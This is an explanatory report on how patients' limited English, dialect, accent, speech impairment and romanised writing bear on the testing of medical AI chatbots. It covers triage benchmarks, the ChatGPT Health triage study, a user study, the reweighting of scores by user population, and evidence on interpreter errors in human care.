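# Limited English Proficiency, Dialect, Accent and Speech Impairment in the Evaluation of Medical AI Chatbots

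## Medical chatbots, how they are tested, and how patients' language varies

A medical chatbot is a program that answers health questions in ordinary conversation. It uses a language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text. Some medical chatbots are general products that people also use for health, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Hospitals and companies build others only for medicine. A patient can ask a chatbot what a lab result means or which treatments exist. Some chatbots also take a medical history by asking about symptoms, their timing and past illnesses. Some do triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and whether the patient should get it at home, at a doctor's office or in an emergency department.

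More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the July announcement of a feature that lets US users connect their medical records. In January the figure was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. In the United States, the health policy organisation KFF (2026) found in May that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In June the Pew Research Center asked US adults about eight health purposes. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% used chatbots for at least one of them, 25% to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

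That last group matters most for safety, because a person who is still deciding whether to see a doctor may have nobody else to catch a chatbot's mistake. Such conversations are not rare. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper that introduces a triage test for patient-facing chatbots, cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which concerned the user's own symptoms or condition.

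### The path of a message

Suppose a man has had tight chest pain for two hours, and it is spreading to his left arm. He may be having a heart attack and should call an ambulance. Language can cause an error at each of the several steps between his symptom and that call.

A patient first has to put the sensation into words. If he does not know the English word "tight", he may say "bad" instead and leave out a detail that suggests a heart problem.

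If a patient types, autocorrect may replace a misspelt word with the wrong one. If he speaks, many systems use speech recognition software to turn his speech into text, and the language model receives only the transcript. A model that reads "pain in my chess" can usually work out what the patient meant. But if "I can't breathe" is transcribed as "I can breathe", the result is a normal English sentence with no sign of the error. Some newer systems instead use an audio language model, which takes sound as input directly but still has to recognise the words.

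Many chatbots next search for medical pages that match the message, or for relevant parts of the patient's own record, and add them to what the model reads. With the user's permission, OpenAI's health feature adds medications, lab results and recent visits in this way. Because the search depends on wording, it can return the wrong pages. In Spanish, for example, "anginas" commonly means a sore throat or tonsillitis. A Spanish speaker who writes "I have anginas" in English may bring up pages about angina, which is pain that occurs when the heart gets too little blood.

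The model then either answers or asks a question first. A good follow-up question, such as "Do you mean your throat or your chest?", can fix problems from any of the earlier steps, but only if the patient understands it and can answer it. OpenAI says its recent models have become better at asking for missing context.

Finally, the patient reads or hears the reply and may or may not act on it. Many fluent speakers also have trouble at this step: *CARE-Bench* cites a 2006 report on a 2003 national assessment, in which 36% of US adults had health literacy at the "Basic" level or below. Trust also affects what a patient does. *Designing Beyond Language* (Huang, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 patient navigators, who help Spanish-speaking patients through the US health system by interpreting, accompanying them to visits and finding resources. The navigators said that low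 literacy, unstable access to technology and the need to disclose sensitive information could undermine trust in AI tools. They were responding to imagined scenarios on storyboards, so the interviews show where experienced helpers expect trouble, not how often it happens.

### One complaint, worded in different ways

"Non-standard language" is a loose label for several things that cause errors at different points on this path. The reference point is standard English, the edited, grammatical variety that textbooks, exams and most test cases use. In standard English, the man with chest pain would write, "I have had a tight pain in my chest for two hours, and it is spreading to my left arm." The table gives invented versions of the same complaint.

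| Factor | What it is | The chest-pain complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Limited English proficiency | Speaking, reading, writing or understanding English less than very well, usually because it is not one's first language | "Since two hours I have pain in the chest, like closed, and it goes until the left arm." |
| Informal English | Everyday wording, slang, abbreviations and typing errors, whoever the writer is | "chest rly tight n killing me 2 hrs now, goin down my L arm" |
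| Dialect | A variety of a language with its own regular grammar and vocabulary | "My chest been tight and hurting two hours now, and it's all down in my left arm." |
| Accent | A pattern of pronunciation, which exists in speech and not in text | The standard sentence, spoken with the final "t" of "chest" silent |
| Speech impairment | A condition that affects producing speech or language | "Chest... tight. Two, two... hours. The arm." |
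| Romanised text | A language written in Latin letters in place of its usual script | "Do ghante se seene mein jakdan aur dard hai, dard baayein haath tak ja raha hai." (Hindi) |

The term "limited English proficiency" describes a person. Such a person's English is one form of second-language English, which is the English of anyone whose first language is a different one. Many second-language speakers are fully proficient. In the example, "closed" replaces "tight", so a reader has to guess at the symptom.

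The dialect sentence contains no mistakes, because speakers of African American English and some Southern varieties regularly leave out "has" before "been" as a rule of their grammar. A system that treats the sentence as broken English misjudges the writer, even if it interprets the chest pain correctly.

Speech impairment covers conditions that have little in common medically. In dysarthria, the muscles of speech are weak or poorly coordinated, so the speaker chooses the right words but slurs them. Stuttering interrupts the flow of speech with repetitions and blocks. Aphasia, which often follows a stroke, impairs language itself and can affect reading and writing as well as speaking. The sentence in the table is one that a person with aphasia might produce.

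The Hindi example is written in the Latin alphabet, so it could be mistaken for English at a glance. The model has to identify the language, handle spelling that has no fixed standard, and then interpret the words. "Haath" can mean hand or arm, so a literal translation could place the man's pain in his left hand instead of his left arm.

These factors often occur together, but they can easily occur separately, so they don't form a single scale from "good English" to "bad English". A doctor who grew up speaking English in Lagos may be fluent and still have an accent that American speech recognition handles badly. A recent immigrant with limited English may write an error-free message by typing slowly and using a spelling checker, then fail to understand the reply. A lifelong English speaker may type a messier message than either of them. Someone who speaks a dialect at home may write standard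 English to a doctor, and a person with severe dysarthria may type like everyone else.

What can go wrong therefore depends largely on whether the patient types or speaks. Accent and dysarthria are present only in speech and typing errors only in text, while dialect grammar and second-language wording can appear in both. Good performance on misspelt messages is not evidence that a chatbot can handle an accent.

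### How many people this concerns

Of these groups, people with limited English proficiency are the easiest to count in the United States, because the government asks about English proficiency every year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Data on Detailed Languages Spoken at Home* (2025) reports that 22% of people aged five and over spoke a language other than English at home in 2017–2021, and that 62% of them spoke English "very well". The other 38%, or about 8% of everyone aged five and over, spoke English less than "very well".

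USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home* gives 2025 figures from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly household survey. About 74.2 million people spoke another language at home, and 63.1% of them spoke English "very well". The other 27.4 million or so had limited English proficiency. Proficiency varied widely by language. Of people who spoke Hindi at home, 85.2% spoke English "very well", compared with 44.4% of those who spoke Vietnamese.

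The figure of 27.4 million people with limited English proficiency rests on a fairly crude survey question. According to the notes to the Migration Policy Institute's *Number and Share of Limited English Proficient (LEP) Persons, by State, 1990-2024*, the survey first asks whether a person speaks another language at home. Those who do then rate their own spoken English, and anyone who answers "well", "not well" or "not at all" counts as having limited proficiency. The figure therefore includes both people who get by comfortably in English and people who speak none. The question covers only speaking, so it may not predict how someone will write to a chatbot. Because the survey doesn't ask it of people who speak only English at home, the count also leaves out most speakers of English dialects and many people who have speech impairments or type carelessly.

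It is much harder to say how many of the 27.4 million use medical chatbots. Kikuchi and colleagues found that more Hispanic adults (39%) than White adults (29%) used chatbots for health. Asian adults had the highest rate (56%), but that figure represents only English speakers. KFF also found more use among Hispanic than White adults, but it conducted 2,407 of its 2,480 interviews in English and the other 73 in Spanish. Neither survey's published breakdown includes English proficiency. Evidence on older digital tools gives some reason to expect lower use among people with limited English. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that these patients used video visits and online patient portals less than other patients during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Chatbots might not follow that pattern, since patients can write to many of them in Spanish or Vietnamese and get an answer in the same language.

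### Triage levels and triage errors

Researchers usually test a medical chatbot with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or cases with a scoring rule. For triage, each case is typically a vignette, a short written description of a patient, and the researchers decide in advance how urgent it is. For example, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes. The researchers defined four levels of urgency in their instructions, from A (least urgent) to D (emergency), and asked each chatbot for a level, a reason and a confidence rating. They then compared the chatbot's level with the correct one.

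A chatbot under-triages a case when it recommends less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triages it when it recommends more. Emergency recall, also called emergency sensitivity, is the share of true emergencies that the chatbot flags as emergencies. A chatbot cannot over-triage an emergency, because no level is more urgent, so its emergency recall and emergency under-triage rate always add up to 100%.

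Take an invented benchmark of 100 cases with three levels instead of four:

| Correct level | Cases | Chatbot says "stay home" | Chatbot says "see a doctor" | Chatbot says "emergency" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 60 | 48 | 12 | 0 |
| See a doctor | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Emergency | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The chatbot flags 8 of the 10 emergencies, so its emergency recall is 80% and its emergency under-triage rate is 20%. It sends 12 of the 60 stay-at-home patients to a doctor, so its over-triage rate at that level is 20%. It gets 86 of the 100 answers right, so its overall accuracy is 86%.

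If someone rewrote the same 100 cases in second-language English and the chatbot missed two more emergencies, with all other results unchanged, overall accuracy would fall only from 86% to 84% because emergencies are rare in this set. Emergency recall would fall from 80% to 60%. The psychiatric study keeps overall accuracy from hiding such a loss by calculating accuracy separately at each level and then averaging the levels with equal weight. In this invented example, that average would fall from about 87% to 80%.

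High recall is not enough either. A chatbot that told all 100 patients to go to the emergency department would have perfect emergency recall but would be useless. It would also do harm by crowding emergency departments, which *CARE-Bench* notes is associated with delays and worse outcomes.

*CARE-Bench* cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) in which ChatGPT Health, an earlier version of OpenAI's health product, under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of non-urgent cases that patients could have managed at home. The psychiatric study recorded only 23 emergency under-triage errors across all its chatbots, but the chatbots gave a high confidence rating every time, so their stated confidence would not have warned a patient of the error.

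Part of the gap between such results may come from how the tests are designed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way a test presents its cases affects how often a chatbot appears to fail. The psychiatric test, for instance, gave every chatbot a definition of the urgency levels, which no real patient would do, and allowed only one message and one answer. *CARE-Bench* criticizes such single-exchange tests because they cannot show whether a chatbot changes its advice when the patient mentions something new, such as the pain in the arm, two messages later.

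## The argument that tests in standard English overstate performance

Suppose a chatbot scores 90% on a published health benchmark. Anyone who doubts that number because of how patients write and speak is relying on an argument with five premises:

1. The main tests of medical chatbots use standard English.
2. Many users write or speak differently.
3. Different wording changes a chatbot's output even when the clinical facts stay the same.
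4. On balance, those changes make the output worse.
5. Nobody corrects the published scores for this.

If all five are true, 90% is too high for the chatbot's users taken together. Without the fourth, the score could just as easily be too low.

A weaker claim, that we don't know how well a chatbot works for second-language users, needs only the first two. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) compares health benchmarks to clinical trials that never report who took part. The usual reporting rules for trials require researchers to describe the people they enrolled, but not to prove that everyone else would have done worse. Rajkomar and colleagues worry mostly about missing age groups and kinds of illness, but the same reasoning applies to language. A benchmark with no second-language English gives no evidence either way about second-language users,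 so the weaker claim is much easier to defend than the claim that the chatbot works worse for them than its score suggests.

### What the benchmarks contain

MedQA is the most widely used medical question-answering benchmark, according to *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Jin, Pan and colleagues built it from multiple-choice questions in doctors' licensing exams and mock exams (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020). It has 12,723 questions in English from the United States, 34,251 in simplified Chinese from mainland China and 14,123 in traditional Chinese from Taiwan.

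One of the English questions describes a 27-year-old man who has pain when he urinates. "He denies gross hematuria or pelvic pain", it reads, meaning he has seen no blood in his urine and his pelvis doesn't hurt. The results of a physical examination and several urine tests follow. No patient writes to a chatbot like this, because the question contains a doctor's notes instead of the man's own words.

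HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer to what patients do. It has 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite that combines many medical benchmarks, a language model generated most of the conversations from a list of situations that physicians had written. The rest came from physicians trying to make models fail and from health questions that people often type into Google. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark and compares it with HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 scoring criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

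HealthBench includes some conversations in languages other than English. The *ClinConsensus* paper describes it as "English-authored" and notes that its makers did not report the mix of languages, but Rajkomar and colleagues had a language model label the language of every conversation. Of the 3,692 that came from consumers, 682 (18.5%) were not in English. Across HealthBench and five other public benchmarks, 96.4% of the 18,707 consumer queries were in English, and all the non-English ones came from HealthBench.

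The label "English" is too broad for the first premise, however. Rajkomar and colleagues sorted queries into English and non-English, and into lay and technical wording. They found lay wording in 93.2%, but lay wording can also be standard English, as in "My chest feels tight." They did not label second-language English, dialect or misspelling. Some of that must be in MedRedQA, one of the six benchmarks, because its 5,081 consumer queries are real people's posts to doctors on public forums. Another 3,271 of the queries are synthetic prompts built around data from fitness trackers.

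Newer tests have changed some of this. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark for conversations about mental health, released in September 2026 and developed with more than 80 licensed experts. A machine-written news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), reports that it has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and that the experts came from 22 countries. If those figures are right, the benchmark covers far more languages than most, but the patients are still artificial. Other recent tests give the chatbot more information than a patient would. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, each message contained every fact relevant to triage and had a median length of 564 words, about a full typed page.

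Individual studies lean even more heavily towards English than the benchmarks do. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Current applications and challenges in large language models for patient care*, reviewed 89 studies and found that 88 had tested models in English, a few of which also tried Arabic, Mandarin, Korean or Spanish. The remaining study used Arabic. The review included only articles available in English, which probably raised the share somewhat. The studies date from 2022 and 2023, when most researchers were testing GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the review is good evidence of early practice but weaker evidence of current practice.

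The first premise holds for exam questions and most vignettes. HealthBench and MedRedQA are partial exceptions, but an overall score on either would not measure how a chatbot handles second-language English.

### Who is on the other end

The second premise is true of the US population, which includes about 27.4 million people with limited English proficiency and many native speakers who type carelessly. Whether it is true of chatbot users has to be inferred. Surveys find that chatbots are popular with groups that include many second-language speakers, and Rajkomar and colleagues cite polling in which uninsured people were also heavier users, often because they had trouble getting or paying for ordinary care. None of this evidence shows what share of health messages are in non-standard English.

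The argument can hold despite that gap, because it requires only a fair number of such users, but the gap prevents any estimate of how large the overstatement is. Some people also move between groups. A Vietnamese speaker with limited English might write in Vietnamese, and the chatbot's English benchmark score would then not apply to her.

### What would count as a worse answer

The argument depends mostly on its third and fourth premises, that wording changes the output and usually makes it worse. Experiments that reword patients' messages test these premises directly, and later sections evaluate the results for each kind of language difference.

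Chatbots often give different answers to the same message. Busch and colleagues found that 34 of their 89 studies raised this inconsistency as a limitation, while 27 noted that answer quality depended on the input. A researcher who sends one message in standard English and one in second-language English, and gets two different answers, therefore can't tell whether the language made the difference. To show that it did, the researcher has to send each version several times and find that the answers differ more between versions than between repeats of the same version.

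Rewriting a vignette in another style without changing the clinical facts is also difficult. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 vignettes in a patient's voice, with instructions to add and remove nothing. A physician with emergency experience compared each rewrite with its original and rejected eight because the urgency or the content had changed. In four of those, the signs of urgency had become milder. If the eight had stayed in, changes in the chatbot's advice caused by the altered facts might have been attributed to style.

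The same person or program also needs to grade both versions. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports a small trial of 30 HealthBench items in six languages, in which a language model graded the English answers and human experts graded all the others. Both models scored lowest in English, below Swahili and Yoruba, but the difference in graders may explain this.

Finally, "worse" triage can mean lower overall accuracy or more missed emergencies. Suppose broken English makes a chatbot more cautious, so that it sends more people to the emergency department whatever is wrong with them. It would over-triage more mild cases and under-triage fewer serious ones, so overall accuracy could fall while the number of missed emergencies also fell. The fourth premise therefore contains two claims, and one could be true while the other is false.

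### The ChatGPT Health triage test

The triage test that has drawn the most public attention in 2026 was a careful study that varied a great deal, but not language. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's new health product between 9 and 11 January, within days of its launch.

The study used 60 vignettes, based on 30 clinical scenarios across 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as lab values and vital signs. Three physicians independently chose the correct level of care from four options: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Half the vignettes had one clearly correct level, while the other half, the "edge cases", had two neighbouring levels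 that were both acceptable.

The researchers then ran every vignette under 16 conditions, made by switching four features between two settings each:

- The patient was Black or white.
- The patient was a man or a woman.
- The message did or did not contain an "anchoring" statement, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious.
- The message did or did not mention an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance or no transport.

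Sixty vignettes under 16 conditions gave 960 responses, each from a fresh conversation. The table shows the results for the 30 clear vignettes.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

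The 51.6% under-triage rate for emergencies, mentioned earlier, comes from the last row, where ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours in 33 of 64 responses. The rate rests on four vignettes and only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who had used his inhaler four times without relief. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), ChatGPT Health missed none of them in 128 responses.

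There is also some doubt about the asthma cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to check a sample of other models' answers to the same vignettes, and the physician disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. One of the journal's referees objected in the published *Peer Review File* that the researchers had not really stress-tested the product 960 times, since most of the 16 variations barely affected the advice.

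Other studies have found lower rates of under-triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and no serious adverse events that researchers attributed to the tools. The cases and definitions differ too much for a direct comparison, but 51.6% is clearly not a general error rate for medical AI.

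Of the four features, only anchoring had a statistically significant effect. In edge cases, the share of responses in which the triage level shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3% with anchoring. But anchoring added a friend's mistaken opinion to the message and did not change how the patient wrote. All 960 messages used the same fixed template in fluent English. Even the race condition changed only the description of the patient, so the messages from "Black" and "white" patients were otherwise identical.

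### Is the error rate a lower bound?

Two referees objected to the clinician-written vignettes used as prompts. One wrote that consumers send "verbose, descriptive, unstructured inputs" and that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled them. The other did not find the vignettes representative of what a real patient would send. Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe the vignettes in similar terms. The vignettes are in the first person, with headings such as "About me", but include exact durations, counted puffs of an inhaler and, in half of them, test results with reference ranges.

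Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed uniform messages to isolate the effects of race, sex, anchoring and access. They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, because their vignettes were complete, orderly and clear. If the product missed half the emergencies under those conditions, they reasoned, it was unlikely to do better with a muddled message from a frightened person. They conceded, however, that only a direct test could establish the direction and size of any difference.

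This is a reasonable guess, since a chatbot can't act on a symptom that the patient never mentions, but the study's own results give grounds for doubt. Adding lab values and other findings to the symptoms raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, yet under-triage of emergencies also rose, from 46.9% to 56.2%. Chance could easily explain a gap of that size in 64 responses, so it doesn't prove that extra detail is harmful. Still, the results don't support the idea that less complete messages lead to more missed emergencies. The template also included an instruction not to ask questions. Outside a test, a vague message might prompt the chatbot to ask about the missing symptom.

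In a partial test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in both the original wording and the patient-style rewrites, after replacing the eight faulty rewrites. The models answered either with a single letter for the level of care or in ordinary prose, which two other models converted into a letter.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers in the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
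|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Patient-style wording slightly improved accuracy when the models had to choose a letter and slightly reduced it when they answered in prose. The 50% in the last row supports the lower-bound argument less than it appears to, because a good part of the change came from forcing conditional advice into one of four categories. The graders classified every answer counted as a miss as "within 24–48 hours", but these answers typically told the patient to be seen that same day and to go straight to the emergency department if some further sign appeared.

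This result weakens the lower-bound claim but can't refute it. A language model wrote the rewrites in fluent English, and they contained all the original facts, so they tested conversational style but not missing information or limited English. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had no access to ChatGPT Health itself, and OpenAI has since rolled out a later version to US users.

### Untested, undecided and harmless

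Summarising the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues as having found no effect of race and no effect of language would be misleading on both counts, for different reasons.

The researchers did not vary the language, so their data are compatible with a large effect of language, a small one or none.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but this difference of 2.7 percentage points is a very imprecise estimate. The 95% confidence interval ran from about −8 to +14 points, so the data are reasonably compatible with the product under-triaging anywhere from 8 fewer to 14 more Black patients than white patients in every hundred. The upper end would be a serious disparity. The interval is so wide because each group had only 16 to 19 under-triaged responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues say they cannot draw a firm conclusion about fairness from these data.

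To support a finding of "harmless", researchers could decide in advance that a difference of 3 points or more would matter, then run a far larger test. If they got an interval from −1 to +1, they could fairly say that any effect was too small to worry about. The section "How to test for the effects of a patient's language" covers how many cases that would take.

A hospital choosing a chatbot for a mostly Spanish-speaking neighbourhood should ask for a test if nobody has run one, and for a bigger test if the existing one was inconclusive. It can stop asking only if a test has ruled out a meaningful difference. A summary that reads "no significant differences were found" may describe either an inconclusive test or one that ruled out a meaningful difference, and readers can tell which only by checking the width of the confidence interval.

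### What happened when people did the typing

Vignette tests leave out the patient. Bean and colleagues instead studied 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, in a randomised study that ran from August to October 2024. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

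Each participant read up to two of ten written scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Each group gave 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at identifying conditions.

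Information was lost both from user to chatbot and from chatbot to user. In conversation with a person, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, far less often than when they read the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out something important. Even when the chatbot suggested the right condition, many users did not include it in their final answer. Two users described the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The difference may be due to sensitivity to wording or to ordinary variation between runs.

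Bean and colleagues required every participant to speak English, but second-language speakers could take part, and a survey beforehand asked everyone how fluent they were. The researchers put their checks for the influence of fluency, education and other background factors in the supplement, and did not split the main results by fluency. Participants had also just read a description of their symptoms in clear English and could borrow its words, an advantage that real patients lack.

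The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% therefore happened among people who could all speak the language. This supports the general suspicion that tests without real users overstate performance, but it gives no estimate of the extra loss from limited English. To measure that loss, researchers would need to compare limited-English patients with fluent people using the same chatbot. If they got 30% with limited-English patients and compared it with the 94.9% the model scored alone, they would blame language for a failure that fluent users share.

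Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted their results. They scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where user accuracy was below 20%. They then replaced the human participants with a language model acting as a patient. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time, but their results poorly predicted which scenarios people would get wrong. The same problem may affect benchmarks like HealthBench, in which a model produced most of the patients' messages.

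All three chatbots are more than two years old, and current models are far more capable, so the percentages are out of date. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would do better with real users or just widen the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well people perform with its help.

### From a test score to a user population

The fifth premise is that nobody corrects the scores for language. Rajkomar and colleagues observe that health benchmarks usually come with an overall score and little description of the queries behind it. They propose that every benchmark publish a profile of its contents, but their proposed profile records language only as English or non-English. Correcting a score for language would require the share of users in each language group and the chatbot's accuracy for each group.

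The correction is simple. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot scores 90% on a test in standard English, and assume for now that it is equally accurate for users who write standard English. Its other users write English as a second language or speak with an accent that its speech recognition handles badly.

| Group | Share of users | Accuracy | Users per 1,000 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English, typed | 75% | 90% | 750 | 75 |
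| Second-language English, typed | 15% | 82% | 150 | 27 |
| Accented voice | 10% | 76% | 100 | 24 |
| All users | 100% | 87.4% | 1,000 | 126 |

True accuracy is the average of the three figures, weighted by the share of users:

0.75 × 90% + 0.15 × 82% + 0.10 × 76% = 87.4%

The published score is 2.6 points too high for users as a whole, a difference most people would ignore. For the accented speakers it is 14 points too high, because they get a wrong answer 24% of the time instead of the 10% expected from the test. The two smaller groups make up a quarter of the users but receive 51 of the 126 wrong answers, or about 40%.

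The overall gap also depends on where the chatbot is used. In a clinic where 20% of patients type standard English, 50% type second-language English and 30% speak with an accent, the same product's accuracy drops to 81.8%. The published score is then 8.2 points too high, even though the software and its accuracy for each group haven't changed.

The test could also slightly understate accuracy. If unusual wording led the chatbot to ask more questions, so that it got 92% right for second-language writers and 90% for accented speakers, its true accuracy in the original population would be 90.3% rather than 90%. The 90% for standard English may also be too high, given how badly fluent participants did in the study by Bean and colleagues. If fluent users get only 80% right, the published score is 10 points too high even before accounting for language differences.

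## How language barriers affect care given by people

A chatbot that misses more emergencies among patients with limited English than among fluent speakers could still improve care for patients with limited English, if the nurses, doctors and dispatchers they deal with now miss even more. Finding out whether it would requires evidence on the care that people give, because benchmarks compare a chatbot with an answer key.

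A language barrier can damage that care in three ways. Information can get lost, as when the man with chest pain doesn't mention that the pain has spread to his arm because he doesn't know how to say it. Information can get distorted, as when he says that his chest feels "closed" and the nephew interpreting for him tells the nurse that he is congested. Finally, the listener can judge the speaker by how he speaks, so a nurse who hears every fact correctly might still take him less seriously because of his halting English. A good interpreter would ask about the arm and correct "congested", but could do little about the nurse's attitude.

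### Harm in hospital

Hospital staff file an incident report when something goes wrong, such as a medication error or a fall, whether or not it harms the patient. In *Language proficiency and adverse events in US hospitals* (2007), Divi, Koss and colleagues analysed 1,083 such reports from six hospitals, covering February to August 2005, with 832 about English speakers and 251 about patients with limited English. The incident caused some physical harm in 49.1% of the reports about patients with limited English and 29.5% of those about English speakers. When there was harm, it was moderate or worse in 46.8% of cases involving patients with limited English and 24.4% of those involving English speakers. Communication failures contributed to 52.4% of incidents among patients with limited English and 35.9% among English speakers.

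These figures measure how serious the reported incidents were, not how often incidents happened. The hospitals found it too burdensome to count admissions by language, so nobody could calculate a rate. Uneven reporting alone could produce much of the gap. For example, each group might have 100 incidents, 30 of them harmful. Staff might report all 100 for English speakers but miss half of the 70 harmless ones for patients with limited English, who are less able to point out a wrong pill. The reports would then show harm in 30% of incidents for English speakers and 46% (30 of 65) for patients with limited English, even though both groups received equally safe care. One hospital also supplied 157 of the 251 limited-English reports.

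Studies that compare risk directly have produced weaker and less consistent results. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients* (Chauhan, Walton and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2005 study that compared 97 children who had a serious medical event in hospital with 475 who did not. Children whose families asked for an interpreter had 1.36 times the odds of such an event, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 2.55, so the result is compatible with modestly lower odds or with more than double the odds. Among Spanish speakers the risk was about twice as high. Earlier studies cited in *Disparities in Rates of Inpatient Mortality and Adverse Events* found no apparent effect of language on deaths in hospital and had conflicting results on length of stay.

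*Association Between Language Use and ICU Transfer and Serious Adverse Events* followed hospitalized children who deteriorated enough that staff called a rapid response team. Children whose families used a language other than English were about 10% more likely to be transferred to intensive care, but no more likely to die or suffer an adverse event. Among these children, those with one or two interpreted conversations a day had 21% fewer transfers than those with less than one. Interpreting may have prevented some transfers, or staff may have had less time to call an interpreter for the sickest children.

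The rise in risk is clearer among patients with communication problems of any kind. In 20 Quebec hospitals, nurses and doctors reviewed the charts of 2,355 adults admitted in 2000–01, looking for preventable injuries caused by the care itself. They found 63 patients with such an injury, mostly from drug errors or poor clinical management. Patients with a communication problem had three times the odds of a preventable injury (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3). But in five of the seven patients who had both a recorded communication problem and a preventable injury, the communication problem was physical, such as deafness. Poor communication is evidently dangerous in hospital, but these numbers don't show how much of the danger comes from language.

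### Interpreters, trained and untrained

Flores and colleagues (2012) recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to a children's emergency department in Massachusetts. Some families had a professional interpreter, some had an untrained one, such as a relative or a bilingual member of staff, and some had none. *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety* (Odedra, Averill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recordings contained 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and that 18% of the errors could have affected the child's care. The table combines figures from Chauhan and colleagues and from a later review, *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*. "False fluency" means using a wrong or non-existent word as if it were correct.

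| | Professional interpreter | Untrained interpreter | No interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| Errors that were omissions | 41.9% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| Errors that were false fluency | 13.6% | 31.6% | 35.9% |
| Errors that could affect care | 12% | 22% | 20% |

Professional interpreters still left things out, but they distorted much less. Having an untrained interpreter was no better than having none for errors that could affect care, though ten visits are too few to be sure. Training seems to matter a lot. Among professionals with at least 100 hours of training, 2% of errors could affect care, compared with 12% among those with less. All of these percentages are shares of the errors made, so they don't measure how many such errors occurred per visit.

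Raters also disagree about which errors count. In a 2003 study of 13 conversations, Flores and colleagues judged that 63% of interpreting errors could have clinical consequences. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* put the share at about half for untrained interpreters in an emergency department. Some errors in the 2003 study clearly could have affected treatment. One interpreter told a mother to put amoxicillin, an antibiotic meant to be swallowed, into both of her child's ears. Another left out the doctor's question about drug allergies.

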